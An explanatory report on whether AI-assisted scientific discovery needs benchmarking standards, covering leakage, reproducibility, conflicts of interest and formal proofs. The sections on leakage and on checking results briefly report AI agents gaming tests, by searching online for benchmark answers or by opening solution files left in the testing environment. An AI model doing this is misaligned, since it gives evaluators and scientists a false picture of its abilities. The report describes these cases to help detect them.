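# Benchmarking standards for AI-assisted scientific discovery: whether they are needed and what they would require

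## What a scientific AI benchmark is and what it means to reproduce one

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with data, a grading method and a metric, used to measure and compare systems. Scientific benchmarks take their tasks from research, such as predicting the shape of a protein, forecasting a storm, analysing a genetic dataset or proving a theorem. Scientists use the scores to choose tools, and companies cite them in public claims about what their systems can do. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

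Computer engineers have long ranked supercomputers by timing them on standard programs, a test in which the choice of data matters little. Machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples, made the data part of the test. *Scientific Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Thiyagalingam, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) therefore gave a scientific benchmark two elements, a dataset and a reference implementation, meaning a working program that others can run and try to beat. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025), which describes a catalogue built for the engineering consortium MLCommons, lists five: a statement of the problem and its constraints, a dataset, defined metrics, a reference solution, and a documented protocol for reproducing that solution. Hawks and colleagues often found that published scientific benchmarks had a dataset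 with no concrete task, code that did not reproduce its results, or undefined metrics.

### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a laboratory has tested 200 compounds and found that 20 bind a certain protein. A developer offers a program that predicts binding from chemical structure.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The questions for the system | "Does this compound bind the protein?", asked 200 times |
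| Data | The material the system receives, and the answer key | 200 chemical structures; the laboratory's measurements |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and limits during the test | A script that feeds in one structure at a time and saves each prediction |
| Grader | The means of marking an answer | A line of code that compares prediction with measurement |
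| Metric | The number that sums up the marks | The share of true binders that the program found |
| Protocol | The written rules: tasks, data, permitted tools, budget, number of runs, grading and analysis | No internet access, one run, a fixed cut-off for calling a compound a binder, all 200 counted |

If the program names 25 compounds as binders and 15 of them bind, it has found 75% of the 20 true binders, and 60% of its nominations are right. It has also classified 185 of the 200 compounds correctly, or 92.5%. The last figure is the highest but the least informative, because a program that answered "no" every time would score 90% without finding any binders. The choice of metric can also change how programs rank. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) reports that the ranking of eight language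 models on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, changed with the metric and even with the way of averaging over questions.

Grading is easy here because every answer is a yes or a no. A research task may instead end in a page of argument, which the grader needs a rubric to assess. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a free-form answer. The grader may be a human specialist or, as in the life-science benchmark LifeSciBench, a judge model, which is an AI model that grades another system's answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to compare a sample of a judge model's grades with human grades.

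A test is unreliable, whatever its metric or grader, if the system had access to the answers. Leakage is information about the test answers that reaches the system before or during the test and inflates its score. If the laboratory had posted its 200 measurements online and the developer had trained the program on them, the 75% score would largely reflect memorisation, a form of leakage called contamination. For leakage during a test, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the examples of a model searching online for benchmark answers or using solution files left in the testing environment. The usual defence is a held-out test set, which consists of tasks or data that the organisers withhold from developers until the final evaluation. CASP, the long-running blind test of protein structure prediction, uses structures that are not yet public. Withholding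 test data can conflict with the aim of open data. The MLCommons rating scheme awards points for findable and accessible data and for a defined test split, but none for withholding the test answers.

### The systems under test

Some of these systems are specialised predictors. A weather model predicts tomorrow's atmosphere from today's, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which recognised protein design and structure prediction, as a sign of how closely AI and these sciences have joined. Less famous examples from Thiyagalingam and colleagues include estimating the redshifts of galaxies from survey data, identifying the phases of a material from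 scattered X-rays, and removing noise from microscope images. Because each program has one kind of input and one kind of output, a tester can usually run it again from a file.

General models are harder to test. These are mostly large language models, trained on large amounts of text, and in research they increasingly work as agents, which run in a loop, use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and choose each next step themselves. BixBench3, for instance, tests agents on biological data. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a methodology from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, divides research into seven tasks: posing a question, running preliminary experiments, searching the literature, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing the data and writing the report. It proposes four kinds of test to cover them. Multiple-choice questions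 and open questions are quick to run. Lab-style experiments follow a model through a research problem under controlled conditions, and field-style experiments record scientists' ordinary use of it at scale. The more realistic tests are harder to repeat, because nobody can rerun a scientist's ordinary work the way they can rerun a set of multiple-choice questions.

An agent's score measures the model and the harness together, because a model may solve a task with a code interpreter and ten hours that it could not solve without them. Outputs also vary between attempts. The AI company Anthropic therefore distinguishes a task from a trial, which is one attempt at it, and calls the complete record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results, a "transcript". The agent's environment can also change. Alampara and colleagues describe an agent that gathers data from websites. If one task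 uses up a site's allowance of requests, the next task fails, so the order of the tasks affects the score. Many leading general models are also closed, meaning that their owners do not release the weights (the learned parameters), so outsiders can use them only through the owner's service, if at all.

### Reproduction and replication

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes two terms that everyday English treats as the same. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. For example, a team attempts a reproduction when it reruns the binding program on the same 200 compounds, and a replication when it assembles and measures 200 new compounds and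 runs the program on those.

*New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), swapped ACM's definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match wider scientific usage. ACM awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. "Reproduced" now means that an independent group got the result with the authors' own artifacts, such as their code and data, and "replicated" means that it did so with artifacts it developed itself. Older computing papers may use the words in the opposite senses.

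Reproduced results can be consistent without being identical. The National Academies expect the same data and code to produce exactly the same numbers in many cases, but they allow an accepted range of variation in others, and they name AI among the areas where researchers are still working out the limits. A language model's answers may differ from run to run even when an evaluator sets its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. One possible cause is how the provider groups requests for processing. A protocol for such a model therefore has to state in advance how far a second score may differ from the first before the reproduction counts as a failure.

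The National Academies cite systematic attempts to reproduce computational results in a variety of fields that failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about their data, code and workflow. Those attempts predate today's language models, which add more components that can change. Even a successful reproduction doesn't show that a result is correct, because rerunning faulty code repeats the fault. If the grading script in the binding example counted missing predictions as correct, every team that used the script would get the same inflated score.

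### Four checks on a result

An outsider can check a benchmark result in four ways, from weakest to strongest: recompute the score from saved outputs, rerun the system, test it on new tasks, or confirm the finding itself by experiment or proof.

Recomputing takes the least work. The checker needs the saved outputs, the answer key, the grading code and the definition of the metric, but does not need to run the model. In the binding example this would take minutes, and it would catch an arithmetic slip, a bug in the grader or the undisclosed removal of a dozen compounds with bad results. If a judge model graded the outputs, the checker also needs its grades and rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code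 and all the settings. Full transcripts can also show problems other than scoring errors, such as an agent opening a file of solutions. However, the checker cannot tell from saved outputs whether they came from the system named in the paper, or whether the developer made ten runs and kept the best.

Rerunning the system addresses both doubts. It requires access to the system, harness, tasks and settings, as well as a computing budget, and it can expose a score that depended on luck, on an unreported setting or on unrecorded human help. A rerun is a weaker check when the model is closed. The system behind a company's interface may change at any time, as Alampara and colleagues warn, and the company may retire it, so they want researchers to store their interactions with the model along with the time of the experiment. A model with public weights can also behave differently across providers,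 which vary in how much text they let the model take in and in the numerical precision at which they run it. A rerun also cannot detect contamination, because a program that memorised the answers will produce them again.

Testing a system on new tasks can reveal that it memorised answers or that its developer tuned it too closely to one test. The checker needs fresh problems of the same kind, reliable answers to them, and assurance that neither reached the developer. For the binding program, that means obtaining and measuring more compounds. A lower score on the new set may mean that the original answers leaked, or only that the new compounds are harder. Running a second, unrelated program on both sets helps to tell which. The drop could also be due to chance. The original test had only 20 true binders, so the 95% confidence interval around a score of 75% runs from about 53% to 89%, and a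 second score of 60% would be only weak evidence against the first. NIST has applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases these quantify the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Nearly identical test items provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Alampara and colleagues estimate that 100 almost identical crystals, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, are equivalent to only about 14 independent tests. The standard formula for equally correlated samples gives only about one.

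Recomputing, rerunning and testing on new tasks all rely on the answer key, which may be wrong. Materials databases often hold calculated band gaps, the energies that determine whether a solid conducts electricity, and a widely used calculation method gives values systematically below the measured ones. As Alampara and colleagues point out, a model trained on such figures can match the calculated answers closely and still be consistently wrong about real materials. A laboratory measurement would reveal this error, but new tasks from the same database would have the same biased answers. Confirming the binding program's results means testing the nominated compounds again by a different method, which takes materials, equipment and perhaps months. Confirming a theorem requires a proof that specialists or a proof-checking program can verify step by step.

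Confirmation is the strongest evidence about a finding but weak evidence about the system that produced it. If one compound binds, the program found a binder, but that result doesn't show how many of its other suggestions were wrong. Confirmation also doesn't depend on the easier checks, because the compound binds whether or not anyone can recompute the program's score.

### Transparency, openness and independent verification

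Which of these checks an outsider can make depends largely on what the developer releases, and the National Academies note that proprietary data and code make checking harder. People often confuse transparency, openness and independent verification. Transparency means that the developer has disclosed the protocol, openness that it has released data, code or weights, and independent verification that an outsider has checked the result. Each can occur without the others. A company may describe its test in full and release nothing, or publish a model's weights without explaining how it obtained the score. An outside laboratory may rerun a test under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the verdict.

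*TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), an update of widely used guidelines on research transparency, makes similar distinctions. Under its "Disclosed" category, researchers state whether their data are available and, if so, where. "Shared and Cited" requires them to cite data in a trusted repository. "Certified" also requires an independent party to confirm that the deposit follows best practice. This certification does not cover rerunning the analysis, which the guidelines treat separately as computational reproducibility. The ACM's badges, as listed in sysartifacts' *Badges*, keep the same distinction. Authors can earn "Artifacts Available" by placing their materials in a public archive, but "Results Reproduced" requires another person or team to have obtained the main results.

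The National Academies found that direct assessments of reproducibility, which rerun the computation, are rare compared with indirect ones, which check whether data and code are available. Indirect assessments are easier, but availability is little evidence of quality. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that both strong and weak research can be transparent, and a test with 20 true binders is imprecise even if all its files are public.

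## Whether shared standards are needed

The case for shared standards starts from the fact that a developer can choose a test that suits its own system, even if it publishes every file from that test. A "standard" may mean a shared test, in which every developer faces the same tasks, data and metric, or shared rules that apply to any test, such as a requirement to report a score's uncertainty. Some objections to standards are strong against shared tests but weak against shared rules.

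### The developer as examiner

In an interview with Allueva y Álava (2026), in *Benchmarking*, Julio Saez-Rodriguez, head of research at the European Bioinformatics Institute, described the problem as a conflict of interest. Developers have to assess their methods while they build them, but if they also determine the final score, the same party develops the method, defines the test and judges the result. Saez-Rodriguez wants independent organisers to run the final evaluation on a held-out test set, as CASP does and as the DREAM Challenges do for other biomedical problems. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded BEACON, a consortium that connects such initiatives.

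Evidence from one area of biology suggests that the conflict has a large effect. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined programs that clean up raw data from a chip measuring DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes. It covered pairs of programs that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later paper by researchers who had developed neither. The newer program won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but only 64.3% of 77 comparisons in the later papers, with ties counted as half.

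Both figures concern the same pairs of programs, so the quality of the programs cannot easily explain the gap. The newer programs still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so there was real progress as well as exaggeration. Buchka and colleagues call their small study illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and the comparisons overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals. They also point out that the bias can arise without dishonesty, because developers look for a bug when their own program gives a bad result but may simply record a bad result from a rival's program.

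A second complaint is that weak tests spread. In *Is your AI benchmark lying to you?*, a 2025 feature in *Nature*, the computational genomicist Anshul Kundaje told Brooks that "bad benchmarks propagate". According to a summary by the website Briefly, Kundaje says that questionable claims about AI models take months to verify and often turn out to be false because of poorly defined benchmarks, which enthusiastic users then misuse. In the same feature, the machine-learning researcher Max Welling compares a good benchmark to a standard metre. But researchers still have to settle what makes one model "better" than another, whereas everyone already agrees on what "longer" means.

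*Transformer models in genomics*, a 2026 review, found that developers do not use a common measure of performance. Some report how well their model classifies a trait, others how accurately it fills gaps in genetic data, and others how many new genetic locations it links to a trait. As a result, the reviewers could not combine the claims of "state-of-the-art" performance, and part of their own comparison had to remain qualitative. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for communities to maintain benchmarks as long-lived infrastructure. Many researchers now build a benchmark for a single paper, alongside the method it is supposed to test.

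### Errors that recur across fields

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for shared standards because the same mistakes recur across fields. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which specialists had found errors in their own field's machine-learning papers. All 22 reviews reported leakage, and together they covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

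Kapoor and Narayanan's survey is good evidence that the problem crosses disciplines, but it does not show what share of AI-assisted science is wrong. They call their count a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same error and most reviewers read the papers without inspecting the code. The proportions also vary widely between reviews. A review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers and a neuroimaging review found them in 18 of 122, while several entries on the list concern a single paper.

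Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars to see how leakage affects conclusions. They started with 124 papers and kept the 12 that focused on prediction, used separate training and test data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better. In the one case where some advantage remained, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, where ordinary peer review had not caught the errors.

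Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that each research community has rediscovered the same pitfalls on its own. Where possible, they recommend the "common task framework", in which impartial third parties supply agreed training data and metrics, keep a secret test set and publish a leaderboard. They also warn that under this framework researchers may focus on one accuracy figure and neglect a model's other qualities.

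### An enzyme paper that passed its own test

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists classify them with Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, four-part codes that run from the general type of reaction to the specific one. Kim and colleagues described an AI model in *Nature Communications* that predicts the code from a protein's sequence. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) recounts that they used a dataset of 22 million enzymes and that the model did well on data set aside for testing. They then predicted functions for about 450 proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions were supposedly unknown. They tested three randomly chosen predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were accurate.

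One of the three proteins was YciO. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied it more than a decade earlier and knew from that work that it did not have the predicted function in living cells. She, Dias and colleagues then checked all 453 predictions against databases and the published literature (*Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions for uncharacterized proteins*, 2025).

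| Verdict of de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already recorded in the protein database UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct, and supported by publications that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Implausible repetition of the same EC number | 126 |

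The last two rows contain 245 predictions, 54% of the total. The verdicts come from expert reading rather than new experiments, and the evidence is more direct for the row of 119 than for the row of 126. Still, some of the errors are clear. For example, the model identified one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce.

The laboratory tests supported the predictions less than they seemed to. YciO carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept one of the three confirmed predictions, consider one uncertain and reject the one for YciO. Even if all three had been correct and chosen at random, they would have been weak evidence about the other 450 predictions, because three successes out of three exclude only success rates below about 37% at 95%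 confidence.

This case only partly supports shared standards. Kim and colleagues followed standard practice by testing on held-out data, but that test measured how well the model recognised functions already in the database, whereas their striking claim concerned proteins with no known function. A rule requiring authors to compare their "new" predictions with the database used for training would have helped, because UniProt already listed the same EC number for 121 of the proteins, and 87% of those entries were in the version behind the training data. But such a rule would not have supplied the microbiology needed to recognise most of the 119 contradicted predictions.

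Thomas points to incentives. The original paper had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention, while the preprint that corrected it received only a fraction of that attention. A standard that depends on specialists checking hundreds of predictions by hand would need some way to reward the specialists.

### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Problems with test design are also common in AI research itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and a language model reduced these to 522, from which 29 specialists selected and assessed 445. Each of the 445 papers presented a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models.

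Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the other 84%, a reader cannot easily tell whether the top model was better or scored higher by chance. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

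These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages probably mean little, but only a very large error could turn 16% into a majority. The review also covers language-model benchmarks up to 2024, most of which are unrelated to scientific discovery.

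Kapoor and Narayanan found the same omission in science. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers they examined compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of the nine reported a score of 0.85 for its model, again on the scale from 0.5 to 1, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95 for that score and found no significant advantage over any of the four rival models.

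### Progress without formal rules

Benchmarks, however, have driven progress in AI for decades with little formal regulation. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes this record in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage narrow goals and gaming, and writes that they "followed no scientific principles". Researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed over them for years, although statistical theory implied they should lock them away. Even so, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported steady improvement in image recognition for nearly a decade. Sceptics of shared standards can therefore reasonably question what formal rules would have added.

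Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one test to another. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

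This history is a better argument against elaborate rules than against shared tests, because ImageNet was itself a shared test. It is also only partly reassuring for scientists, who often need the figure as well as the ranking. A ranking can help a chemist choose between two binding programs, but a chemist deciding whether to buy the 25 compounds selected by one program needs to know how many are likely to bind. When developers choose their own tests, even the ranking may be unreliable, as happened with the methylation programs.

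Hardt doubts that the old stability will last. Testers do not know what data a language model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Many benchmarks now also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and on popular ones, adding a weak model can change the order of the leading models. Hardt therefore calls for a proper science of benchmarks, defending their past usefulness but not the lack of method behind it.

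### What a shared test can leave out

A different worry is that shared tests direct research too effectively. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that any dominant way of selecting research favours what it can measure and sidelines the rest. Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with the drawback he and Kapoor noted in 2023.

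Lotfi and colleagues borrow the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. The researchers think that ideas in research often develop this way, and that they must survive a period of looking uncompetitive. Their main example is neural networks, which lost ground in the late 1990s and early 2000s to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the day. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. A new approach also starts at a disadvantage because its competitors have had years of tuning on the standard tests. Lotfi and colleagues add that benchmark assumptions are now entering AI regulation, where they will be much harder to revise than the habits of a research community.

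The loss of ideas is plausible, but its size is unknown because nobody can count the ideas that were abandoned. Every example in the argument, including neural networks, eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their position to the case for protecting biodiversity, which people accept without knowing which species will prove essential. They also cite research showing that AI work has concentrated on narrower themes, but they acknowledge that computing costs and the structure of the industry contribute to that.

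Lotfi and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of question. Some, such as whether a photograph contains a bird, have answers that do not depend on who is judging. Others, such as whether an AI system is safe, require people to agree first on what success means. Lotfi and colleagues are most concerned about benchmarks for the second kind, though they do not want to abandon benchmarks for either. Their argument therefore applies less to scientific questions such as a protein's measured structure, which is closer to the first kind.

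Much of biology falls in between, however. Schwartz and colleagues warn that metrics and human labels reflect what researchers already expect to find, so a test may penalise the methods best able to discover something new. If a benchmark for important genetic variants omits some classes of variant, a developer who tunes a model to it may suppress real findings.

Organisers can reduce this risk by not naming a single winner. In a 2025 challenge, developers generated artificial gene-activity data to stand in for private patient records, and had to balance realism, usefulness and privacy. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* found that no method did consistently well on every aim, and concluded that a leaderboard was the wrong format. Reporting rules carry even less of this risk, since requiring researchers to state the uncertainty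 of a score, for example, does not tell them which ideas to pursue.

### Differences between fields

The sciences may also be too varied for one standard. Even a protein structure, one of the clearest reference answers in biology, is a snapshot of a molecule that can move, and scientists often have to take the protein out of its natural conditions to measure it. The boundaries of a "cell type" are partly a matter of judgement. Schwartz and colleagues note that when researchers want to predict how a cell responds to losing a gene, many measurements destroy the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after.

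Researchers can disagree about the right metric even within a single task. Saez-Rodriguez gives the example of large models trained on data from individual cells. On one common measure, they did no better than simple linear models at predicting the effects of changes to cells, but other researchers have argued that deep-learning models do better on different measures. An official standard that fixed one metric early would in effect have decided the scientific question of which models predict better.

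The usual answer is to standardise at a higher level and let each field choose its own tests. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) proposes a version of this for large biomedical models, in which testers would first write a specification of the task's priorities and then design tests to fit it. AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a more general attempt, in which 19 researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on 32 items that scientists should report when they use machine learning.

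That agreement shows that a common list is possible, and the recurrence of leakage in 30 fields is a reason to have one. The agreement is weaker evidence that the wider scientific community would accept the list. Most of the 19 had organised or spoken at a workshop called "The Reproducibility Crisis in ML-Based Science", so they already saw a need for reform.

### The burden on small groups

Following rules usually takes resources, which large organisations can spare more easily. Schwartz and colleagues say that universities may lack the means to validate the largest models well, because doing so can involve retraining a model with parts removed to see what each part contributes. Lotfi and colleagues argue that competition on shared tests already rewards groups with computing power and engineers. They cite research showing that undisclosed private testing has helped a handful of companies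 on a leaderboard.

Shared tests can also help small groups. *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* (2025) argues that a varied, accessible collection of neutral datasets and metrics makes it easier to develop new methods. A two-person team then does not have to collect its own test data and can compare its results directly with a large laboratory's.

A standard can therefore help or hurt small groups, depending on what it requires. Kapoor and Narayanan's form for detecting leakage has 21 questions, which take little work to answer compared with retraining a large model. But answering them takes expertise, and they admit that authors and reviewers without a background in machine learning may miss the subtler errors. A small laboratory outside computer science may have more trouble finding someone who can answer the questions properly than finding the time.

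### From poor benchmarks to better ones

Even if most benchmarks are as poor as their critics say, a shared standard would help only if the faults persist because developers lack common rules or an independent examiner. Supplying these must also change what developers do by enough to be worth the cost. If the faults come from scarce data, missing expertise or pressure to publish, developers could comply with a standard and go on making the same mistakes. Some claims also do not need a benchmark, because others can check a single discovery directly.

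Buchka and colleagues come closest to testing this premise, because they compare verdicts on the same programs from authors with a stake in them and from neutral authors. Their result supports independent testing more than written rules. The neutral authors had no common protocol, and Buchka and colleagues say there is no gold-standard procedure for such comparisons.

The evidence for written rules is thinner. Kapoor and Narayanan applied their leakage form to the four flawed civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the error in each. But they had designed the form and already knew what was wrong, so the exercise cannot show that authors who filled it in would find their own mistakes. It also does not show whether checklists change what researchers do.

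Partial standards can also fail. Seven of the 22 reviews in the original leakage survey reported problems even though researchers had used standard datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that fields had often agreed on the data but not on how to divide them into training and test sets, or which metric to use. That explanation suggests a fuller standard would help. A sceptic could reply that researchers will always find some choice that the rules leave open, and the survey does not show which view is right.

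CASP is the most impressive example on the other side. Schwartz and colleagues credit it with giving structure prediction a major impetus by showing which methods were real improvements. It showed that Rosetta was far ahead of its competitors, and later that AlphaFold2 had overtaken methods of that kind. But laboratories were also steadily producing new structures that they could keep secret for a few months, and AlphaFold2 depended on decades of public data and a large investment in computing. Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without CASP. The example makes it credible that shared standards speed up progress in fields where organisers can obtain fresh, reliable answers and hide them until the predictions are in. It is much weaker evidence for fields that have no such answers.

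A flawed test also does more damage when it is shared, because the flaw affects everyone who uses it. Kundaje's complaint about bad benchmarks would then apply to the standard. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how researchers used statistics and a language model to find suspicious questions in nine popular AI benchmarks. Of the questions they flagged, 84% had demonstrable flaws. One benchmark marked "5 dollars" wrong because the answer key had "$5". In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised. The researchers want benchmark owners to keep correcting their tests after publication. According to Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, most of the owners agreed that measurements should be more reliable but were often reluctant to commit to the upkeep.

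## Stating the claim: one discovery, a success rate or a comparison

Even a good shared benchmark can settle only some of the claims developers make about AI and discovery. For example, if a company announces that its AI has discovered a compound that binds a certain protein, that announcement can contain up to five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that an outsider needs | Access to the AI system |
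|---|---|---|
| The result is true | A measurement showing that the compound binds | Not needed |
| The result is new | A search of papers, patents and databases | Not needed |
| The AI found it with little human help | The prompts, the full transcripts and a record of what people chose or corrected | Not needed if the records are complete and trustworthy |
| The system succeeds at a given rate | The outcome of every attempt on a defined set of tasks, including the failures | Needed for a rerun |
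| The system beats another one | The outcomes of both systems on the same tasks, with comparable budgets | Needed for a rerun of both |

A benchmark measures performance over many tasks, so it is relevant to success rates and comparisons but of little help with a single result. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. When de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked the enzyme predictions for *E. coli*, 136 were correct but not new, because UniProt already contained them. The main idea behind a result that is true and new can still have come from a person.

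### Checking a result without the model

If anyone can check a discovery directly, a benchmark standard may seem unnecessary. Mathematicians argued about this in September 2026, after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) urged mathematicians to adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science, which would require anyone who uses AI agents to explain in detail how the agents reached the result, as well as supply the proof. A reader named Andrew replied that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Another reader asked whether someone who supplies a verifiable counterexample has to explain how they found it.

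These readers are right about truth. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, is a clear example. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so it is not a new discovery, but Anthropic has since produced a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how its author checked the proof by compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines of AI-generated code. This check required the code and a powerful computer, but not the AI system that wrote the code.

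Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who or what wrote it. Xena explains what people should still ask before they trust AI-generated code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The post gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A formal statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem would be a worse mistake, because Lean would accept its proof.

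A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such errors, but the work grows with the number of definitions involved. Mathlib, Lean's human-checked library, lacks some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. A formal statement of the conjecture therefore relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code when Xena described it. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

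The code also has to compile. When the blogger first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his or her machine quickly ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent the blogger a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outsider can therefore verify a very large proof without the model, but may need a large computer to do it.

### What a proof leaves out

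A formal proof does not show who had which idea, how much the search cost or how many attempts failed. If a mathematician guided the AI system, the proof also doesn't show how far the system would have got with a less expert guide or with only the problem statement. Nor does it show the system's success rate, because it would be equally valid whether the system had tried one famous conjecture or had failed at 500 others first.

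Woit accepts that repeatability matters less in mathematics than in experimental science, because mathematicians can check the proof. He still wants the details, so that mathematicians could adopt the methods and treat a result that came from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that rested on human insight. The details would also help settle priority, because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes for a year, with some help from AI agents, before OpenAI's announcement.

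The Navier–Stokes case also shows that people can help a model in ways that its prompt does not show. According to OpenAI's account, which Woit quotes, the company began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two problems of this rank had been solved. Such rumours are useful to anyone deciding where to spend a large budget, and Woit cites an estimate of more than $10 million for this effort. Even if the model received only the problem statement, people had chosen that problem and decided how long to continue.

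### What mathematicians asked for, and what OpenAI released

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, and they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer (2026), one of the nine, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

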